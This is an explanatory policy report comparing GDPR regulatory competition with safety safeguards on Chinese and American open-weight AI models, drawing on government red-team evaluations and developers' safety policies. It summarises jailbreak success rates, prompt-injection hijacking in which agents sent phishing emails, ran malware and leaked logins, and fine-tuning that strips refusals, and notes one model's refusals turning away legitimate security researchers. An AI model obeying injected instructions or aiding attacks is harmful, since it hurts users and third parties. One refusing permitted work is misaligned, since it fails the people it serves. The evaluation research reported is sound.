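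Facebook also announced new privacy protections for everyone, and showed European and American users essentially the same policy. But until then its Irish subsidiary had been the official provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. The GDPR covers companies in the EU wherever their users live, so these users would have gained its protection. Before the law took effect, Facebook made its American company their provider instead. They kept the same app and mostly the same written policy, but could no longer complain to a European regulator.

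Facebook did not apply its promises equally either. It said it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. That was true in the EU, but the feature was already on for many American users. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) included this in the case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019. American law did not require Facebook to offer Americans European rights, but the FTC can punish a company for breaking a promise in its privacy policy.

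A company can still withdraw a promise. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their data. Nine months later it limited this option to users "in certain jurisdictions".

Other companies treated European users differently from the start. Three days before the GDPR took effect, Amazon changed the privacy policy on its European sites but not on its American one. Some American newspapers, including the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, blocked visitors from the EU. Bradford counts market size among her conditions for the Brussels effect, but a local American newspaper earns little from European readers, so the size of the European market gave it no reason to comply.

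All these companies faced the same law, but they differed in how cheaply they could separate their European users from the rest and how much they cared about keeping those users. Separation was usually cheap, because a website can guess where visitors are and show them different pages. Frankenreiter's results suggest that most companies will treat European users separately when a rule is expensive to follow and they see no advantage in following it elsewhere.

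An open model's developer can split its hosted service in the same way, by filtering requests from the EU but not from elsewhere, though it can't easily vary testing before release by region. Blocking Europe would also be less effective than it was for the newspapers, because if a developer refuses to offer a model to people in the EU, someone else can copy it to a site they can reach.

### Ireland and the charge of lenient enforcement

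The GDPR also created a kind of competition inside the EU. When a case involves several member states, the lead regulator is the one in the country where the company has its main European office. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission handles many of the most important cases. Critics, including the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, have long accused it of being slow and lenient.

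Ireland has an incentive to be lenient because it gets the tax revenue and the jobs, while nearly all the harm from weak enforcement falls on other countries, since only about 1 per cent of the EU's people live in Ireland. In the earlier game between two jurisdictions, a share that low makes loosening attractive even when the gain is small. But most of these companies had come to Ireland before 2018, largely for its low corporate tax, so they can't have chosen it for how it would enforce a law that didn't yet exist.

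Defenders of the Irish regulator can point to its fines. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Actonic's *Data protection laws 2026* lists this as the largest GDPR fine. The previous record was Luxembourg's €746 million fine against Amazon in 2021. The Irish regulator also fined TikTok €345 million in 2023 over children's data.

The Meta fine is a weaker defence than it seems. The Irish regulator had wanted to order Meta to stop the transfers without fining it. Other national regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, told Ireland to impose a fine, which came to about 1 per cent of Meta's annual turnover, a quarter of the legal maximum. The case is weaker evidence of a strict Irish regulator than of other member states' ability to overrule a lenient one. Congress puts similar pressure on Delaware, but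 the board can intervene in a single case.

The differences between regulators extend well beyond Ireland. Decarolis and Firullo, in *Unlocking growth*, find that national authorities interpret the GDPR differently and that their incentives affect how closely they supervise companies. Johnson's (2024) review of economic research on the law cites several studies in which its effects varied with how strict companies thought their national regulator was. The GDPR therefore didn't produce a uniform standard even within the EU, despite its large fines.

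### Small companies paid more

Strict rules can also weaken competition. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular websites made most of the changes after the GDPR, while the world's thousand most visited websites changed little. Small websites may have had more careless practices to correct, but large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and consent systems over far more users.

Companies that supply tracking and advertising tools lost business overall, but Google lost less than the others, so its market share grew. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, whose results Peukert and colleagues cite, found that the most popular websites reduced their contacts with outside companies by 15 per cent, while concentration among those companies rose by 17 per cent. A website can be liable for violations by its suppliers, so when it cuts back it presumably keeps those that seem safest or that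 it can't do without.

This doesn't show that the GDPR was a mistake, since people may want more privacy even if it makes the market more concentrated. But it gives small companies a reason to oppose strict rules and lets politicians argue for looser ones in the name of competition.

### The EU proposes to ease its own rules

That argument has had some success in Brussels. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Commission promoted the package as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

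The most far-reaching change was to the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information that somebody could use to identify a person would not always count as personal. If a company couldn't easily make the identification itself, the GDPR might not apply to what it did with the data. *Ranking* (2026), by noyb, the privacy group that Schrems chairs, argues that this could have put even online advertising outside the law. The Commission also wanted to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent.

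The member states rejected the new definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that their negotiating position, agreed in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition. The Council accepted several of the other changes, with conditions. Companies could use sensitive data to train AI models if they followed certain safeguards, and websites would need consent for fewer kinds of cookies.

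Neither side is happy with the agreement. Rudl (2026), in the German report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says it often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy. Earlier in the year, Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, had complained that the Council was retreating from simplifying GDPR rules (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree its own position before the final negotiations can start, and noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament. Turki (2026) notes in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that the changes were still only planned in mid-November.

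It is hard to say how much foreign competition contributed to the changes. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said they would "boost competitiveness and innovation", which suggests that the EU is worried about falling behind. But European companies had complained about paperwork and cookie banners for years, and would have done so without American or Chinese rivals. If there is a race to the bottom here, it is slow, since the Commission's boldest proposal has already failed to win enough support from the governments that would supposedly benefit from it.

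If the EU loosened the GDPR, the laws that other countries modelled on it would not automatically loosen too. Albania's 2024 law, for example, would be stricter than the EU's on any point the EU relaxed, until Albania's parliament changed it. Companies that chose to follow the GDPR worldwide could react much faster, because they would only have to rewrite a privacy policy.

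## Do safeguards on open models differ by country, and is the gap closing?

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have published most of the detailed tests of Chinese open models. They have repeatedly found that leading Chinese open models refuse fewer dangerous requests than leading American models. But nearly all the American models in these comparisons were closed, so the difference could be due to the country of origin, the release of the weights, or both.

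### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results on 19 benchmarks, two of which are about safeguards.

For the first, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with things like phishing and malware 95 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

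CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

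CAISI is not neutral. NIST's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's job includes assessing what the government calls adversary AI. CAISI itself warned of "methodological limitations" in its measurements, according to MeriTalk's *caisi report finds american ai dominates deepseek lags*. Bias could affect which tests CAISI runs and how it presents the results, but is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 94 to 8.

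CAISI's next reports on Chinese open models focused on topics other than safeguards. CAISI measured the capability and political censorship of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covered capability and cost but not safeguards (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

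### GLM-5.2 did well on some tests and badly on others

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open model in the world. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the most detailed safeguard results for any Chinese open model so far.

| What CAISI tested | How GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
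| 10 tasks in developing exploits, which are attacks that take advantage of a software flaw | Never refused, in up to 300 messages per task |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but many more than the American models, and in more detail |
| Hijacking with the best of 31 public attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with new attacks found by an automated search | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones |

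The first two rows show that GLM-5.2's hacking safeguards depend heavily on whether a request looks malicious. CAISI gave each of the 30 requests a clearly harmful or unauthorised purpose. In the exploit tasks, the model had to build the most powerful exploit it could, given a real flaw in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser and the patch that fixed it. Security researchers do this work legitimately, so a developer might reasonably want its model to help them, but it can't check who is asking once it has published the weights.

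SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reached a harsher verdict. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's tasks probably resembled technical work more than openly malicious requests, which would make its results compatible with CAISI's. If so, Opus 4.7's refusals suggest that it would also turn away many legitimate security researchers.

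GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open models that CAISI tested, which included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. If a company uses GLM-5.2 to handle its email, resistance to hijacking protects the company, so Z.ai has a commercial reason to provide it. Resistance to jailbreaks protects strangers, for example when the model refuses a dangerous biology question. GLM-5.2 was strongest on resistance to hijacking, which customers have most reason to want, but a single model can't show that this is a general pattern.

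CAISI treats all its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals.

### Kimi K3's weights came out four days after a warning

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together before the weights were published. The model's hosting setup limited which tests they could run, so they focused on tests of hacking.

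They published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks in any of their tests. The more reassuring finding was that K3 was not very good at it by the standards of the time:

- On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's code, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.
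- K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
- In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 completed it in one of its ten attempts.

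The American models were tested with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores compare the models' capabilities, not what the public can get them to do. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

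Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), so the finding did not delay the release. In its announcement, carried in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, the company focused on the model's architecture, training and efficiency, and said that anyone could now download and deploy it.

Four days is very little time to change the safeguards of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so postponing the release was probably the only substantial response available. Moonshot may have thought a delay unnecessary, since the same report showed K3 well behind the best American models. But K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking, so the release increased what people could do without any provider monitoring them.

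### What Chinese testers have found

China also tests its own models. The best-known programme belongs to CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of the risks from models that write code. CAICT examined nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, the best rating.

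The complaint that these models give way under pressure also comes from within China, where CAICT's findings are roughly in line with the foreign ones. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200 per cent more often under attack.

But CAICT kept most of its results anonymous, and a buyer who knows that two of 15 models are high risk can't avoid them without knowing which two. The Paris MoU's black list hurts bad ship registries because it names them. CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026 and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, which could put more pressure on developers if the results name the models.

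Chinese testers also count some things as safety that CAISI would not. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford as saying that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A Chinese developer can therefore put a lot of work into safeguards without doing much about the dangers that CAISI and AISI measure.

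### Is it the country or the openness?

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it used the American models as the public gets them, with their filters and other system-level safeguards on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. The two groups therefore differed in openness and filtering as well as country.

This was a sensible choice for CAISI's purpose, because someone looking for help with a crime can choose between a filtered American service and an unfiltered Chinese download, and CAISI measured that difference. But it is a poor way to find out whether Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. The American models would probably have refused less without their filters, and GLM-5.2 might have refused more on Z.ai's own service. CAISI acknowledges that results from that service could differ.

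A fairer test would compare open models from several countries under the same conditions. The evidence of this kind is thin and partly old:

- In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and Robust Intelligence, a security firm Cisco had bought, tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek R1, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B and four closed American models, as SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* describes. The attacks worked every time on R1 and 96 per cent of the time on Llama. They also worked 86 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 26 per cent of the time on its o1.
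- CAISI's 2025 comparison included an American open model, gpt-oss. If the 5 to 12 per cent range for American models covers gpt-oss, it resisted jailbreaks about as well as the closed models did.
- Cisco's *how safe are gpt oss safeguard models* later tested four versions of gpt-oss against adversarial prompts, but all four came from OpenAI, so the results can't be used to compare countries.
- *K2-Horizon* (2026) put several open models through the same safety tests. K2-Horizon is a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi. Its developers gave each model 88 English-language safety tasks, collected 16,458 graded answers per model, and used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for comparison. They also ran 311 tasks for agents, adding GLM-5.2. This design avoids mixing up country and openness, but the developers were testing their own product,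 and they included no American or European open model.

Llama did almost as badly as R1, which suggests that weak resistance is a general problem with open models. But gpt-oss, released about six months after that test, may have done nearly as well as closed models, which would mean that an open developer can build in decent resistance. Resistance also depends heavily on the individual model, since GPT-4o and o1 performed very differently even though both are closed models from the same company. More recently, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed American models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web.

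No public test seems to compare the newest open models from all three regions. Such a test would need to include GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from China; Ergo, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra from the United States; and Mistral Large 4 from France. CAISI could run one fairly easily, since it already downloads Chinese weights and tests them on its own servers, and would only have to do the same with the American and French ones.

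For now, the evidence is strong that Chinese open models have weaker safeguards than closed American models, at least for hacking and biology. The evidence that they have weaker safeguards than American or European open models is much less convincing.

### What developers publish about safety

As another basis for comparison, the table lists what developers published about safety for six releases, all of them open models.

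| Model | Developer | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | OpenAI, United States | Tests of the model after OpenAI had retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Z.ai, China | No results on hacking ability, hijacking or refusals, and no safety framework for the model |
| Inkling (July 2026) | Thinking Machines Lab, United States | An account of its own evaluations, early testing by four outside organisations, and retraining to look for worst cases |
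| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot, China | A technical report whose advertised contents were architecture, training methods and performance |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Moonshot, China | Scores on a hacking test, with and without measures to reduce the model's hacking ability |
| K2-Horizon (November 2026) | Institute of Foundation Models, United Arab Emirates | Results of safety tests for chat and for agents, with other open models for comparison |

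OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab disclosed much more than Z.ai did, including, most importantly, tests of retrained versions of their models. Chinese frontier AI rules don't require developers to regularly attack their own models to find weaknesses, according to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan that ChinAI cites. This kind of testing is therefore largely up to the company.

The table may make American developers look better than they are, because OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab are among the more careful ones. Meta and Mistral had disclosed much less by mid-2025. Mistral has since released Shieldstral, a small open model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital or bank that runs an open model can add it as a filter, but someone who wants to misuse the model will leave the filter out.

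Disclosure is also an imperfect guide to what a company does. Z.ai may have tested GLM-5.2 for dangerous abilities without publishing the results, since it helped write a risk framework for open models that same year. But outsiders can't give a developer credit for tests they don't know about, and other developers can't learn from them.

### How far behind are open models?

The harm that weak safeguards can do depends on the model's capabilities. AISI, CAISI and the research group Epoch AI have all estimated how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. They compare an open model with the closed model that performs about equally well, then count the months between their releases.

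| Who measured it | Open models | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall capability | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 months |
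| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |

CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 come from matching it to other models. CAISI found it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index for its overall figure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the 32-step network attack. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated open models' abilities because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

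AISI could measure all this because DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards barely hindered the testing. The model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

The open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who fails nine times out of ten can afford many more attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

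The lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model becomes good at finding flaws in software, its developer can monitor users, block the ones who misuse it and give security teams early access, so they can find and fix flaws before an open model of similar ability appears. A hospital may manage to replace its most vulnerable systems if the lag is ten months, but many hospitals probably won't if it is four. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI makes a similar point in The Next Web's article, saying that ransomware gangs can change tactics within a week but hospitals can't.

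When open models lack strong, lasting safeguards, the lag is most of the protection that defenders have, so weak safeguards matter more as it shrinks. A short lag would be less of a problem if safeguards were strong and lasting, because a capable open model would still refuse to help many attackers.

However, a lag in months can be misleading because it doesn't show how dangerous open models have become. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models stay five months behind, they will make a similar jump, but the lag will still be five months.

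### Are safeguards getting better or worse?

Public tests have rarely measured the same safeguard in the same way on successive models from one developer. The results that come closest to this show different trends for different safeguards.

At least some Chinese models have probably become more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking. In 2025 CAISI found that a common jailbreak worked almost every time, even on DeepSeek's most secure model. In 2026 it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests even when public jailbreaks were used, and that no public hijacking attack worked on it. But some of the apparent progress may just be a difference between the two companies, since GLM-5.2 also did better than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on the same tests in 2026. CAISI's tests may also have changed between the two reports.

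Refusals of hacking work that isn't openly malicious show no sign of improvement. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit tasks in July 2026, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work later that month. It is also hard to call this a decline, because there are no comparable results for earlier models from Z.ai or Moonshot. If those models also refused nothing, the refusal rate could not have fallen.

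The clearest change in a developer's practice came in October, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training while keeping general coding skills, so that the open weights would not extend the frontier of hacking ability. Such filtering can still offer some protection after someone has undone the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

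Moonshot also measured the effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, Moonshot's score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The cuts reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. So Moonshot added a safeguard that K3 apparently lacked, but still released a model far better at hacking than K3.

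The effect may be small partly because Moonshot started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, and the new filtering presumably couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. General coding skill is also useful for hacking, so a developer can reduce hacking ability only so far without damaging coding ability. The scores don't show whether the reduction would last if someone else trained the model further.

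In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the account of these cuts frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights were out. AISI has since tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. No open model had reached that level before, though neither model completed the hardest network. AISI thinks the lag has stayed broadly the same since July. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests during the testing.

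## Do developers weaken safeguards because rivals release open models?

The best evidence on this comes from developers' own decisions, such as relaxing a rule after a rival's release or publishing a model because similar ones were already available. Several companies have explained such decisions, usually with some form of the marginal-risk argument.

### How small increases in risk add up

In most safety-critical industries, a company judges each product against fixed criteria. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers increasingly ask how much risk a model adds to some baseline, but they don't all use the same one. A company might compare its model with an internet search, the tools that existed in 2021, or whatever its competitors have already released.

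A baseline set by competitors' models rises with every release. Suppose the models already available carry a risk of 100 on some scale, and six developers take turns releasing a new model every two months. Each developer makes its model 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already out, which is the most its rule allows.

| Release | Time | Risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the start |
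|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 months | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 3rd | 6 months | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 6th | 1 year | 177 | 10% | 77% |
| 12th | 2 years | 314 | 10% | 214% |

After two years the risk has more than tripled, yet each developer has released only two models and can truthfully say that each added 10 per cent. If the developers had agreed to limit the risk to 50 per cent above its original level, the fifth release would have broken the agreement by raising it to 61 per cent above.

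*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" for open models, which a company can't withdraw if the risk turns out to be too high.

Still, developers have good reasons to look at what is already available. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools. More capable models don't have to cause more harm either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that better defences could keep the added risk low. In the example, the risk would stay close to 100 if software patches and other defences cut it by about 9 per cent between releases.

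If the other five developers would reach the same level of risk anyway, the sixth protects nobody by holding back. But if the 10 per cent rule is what limits them, each release also lets the others go further. If one developer stops releasing models, there are ten releases in two years and the risk reaches 259 instead of 314. A developer that counts only the 10 per cent its own model adds will miss the further risk it allows its rivals to add.

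It also matters whether the baseline includes closed models. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. Few would qualify, because open models have so far trailed the best closed models. But an open model can add risk even if a closed one has the same abilities, because the closed model's provider can filter requests and block users.

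### OpenAI tests gpt-oss against Chinese models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model since 2019. Foreign competition probably influenced the decision. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. When it launched gpt-oss, OpenAI argued that open models help organisations that can't afford or can't use a hosted service, and that the world should have capable ones made in the United States.

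But the competition did not make OpenAI skip testing. In July it postponed the release to do more, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

In the main test, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. The company first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without damaging its general abilities. Then it trained the model to solve biology problems using a web browser. In one exercise, OpenAI's o3 inserted errors into laboratory protocols and gpt-oss learned to find them.

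OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests and with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on everything else. It was the most capable of the open models, but mostly by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on questions about protocols. It was clearly ahead of all three only at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability to what was already available.

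OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore probably makes gpt-oss's added risk look somewhat larger than it was.

OpenAI says it gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it couldn't intervene after releasing the weights. So foreign open models helped justify the release, but they may not have changed the outcome. OpenAI's policy requires strong safeguards once a model reaches its "High" level of capability, and even the retrained gpt-oss was below that level, so it would apparently have passed even if no Chinese model had existed.

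The study also shows how quickly the baseline can move. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran its own tests for OpenAI but could not include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they came out too late. Özcan and colleagues call the approach a moving target and object that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw it. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. At least in the short run, these rivals did not follow OpenAI's example.

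### What safety policies allow if a rival is careless

Most leading American developers publish policies setting out which safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon take account of the risk from competitors' models. The paper warns that in practice a company might lower its own safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

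OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause, which lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

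OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is weak if that developer has published an open model, because almost any filter on OpenAI's own service would meet it. The condition about overall risk limits OpenAI more, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

However, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the High level in biology by considering how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A careless rival could therefore change the safeguards OpenAI requires for a dangerous model, but not whether OpenAI classifies the model as dangerous.

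Google DeepMind's version is looser. The company considers the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models, among other things, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The clause doesn't require Google DeepMind to stay stricter than its rivals or to announce that it relied on the comparison.

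Meta has moved in the other direction. According to Meta, its earlier policy set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised this wording for narrowing the thresholds. Read literally, the wording meant that Meta's model could not cross a threshold if any other model could already enable the same attack. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that policy in April 2026. It sets thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, which a model can do even if another model already does.

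| Company | How a rival's model can affect the decision | Limits on this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may require fewer safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public announcement, and stronger safeguards than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | It may judge that its own model adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards | Part of a wider judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |
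| Meta | It compares each model with similar ones to anticipate risks and choose safeguards | Safeguards required if the model would substantially contribute to an attack |

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of its clause, and in May 2026 it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. There is no public sign that Google DeepMind has relied on its clause either, but it could do so without telling anyone.

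### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. It says this situation has not yet arisen but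 seems likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety rules. And some protections it might need later, such as security that could stop the most capable government hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

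Still, competition was an important reason. Semafor quotes an executive as telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Critics asked why any other company should make such a promise if one that presents itself as unusually careful can't keep it.

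This is the clearest case of a developer lowering a standard because its rivals might not match it. Anthropic gave up a promise about the future, but said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also introduced regular risk reports, some of which outside experts will review. Whether the change leaves everyone worse off is disputed, since Anthropic believes that pausing while rivals continued could make the world less safe.

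It is also weak evidence about open models. Anthropic referred to other frontier developers in general, and the most capable were American companies with closed models. Anthropic would have faced much the same problem if nobody in China had published any weights.

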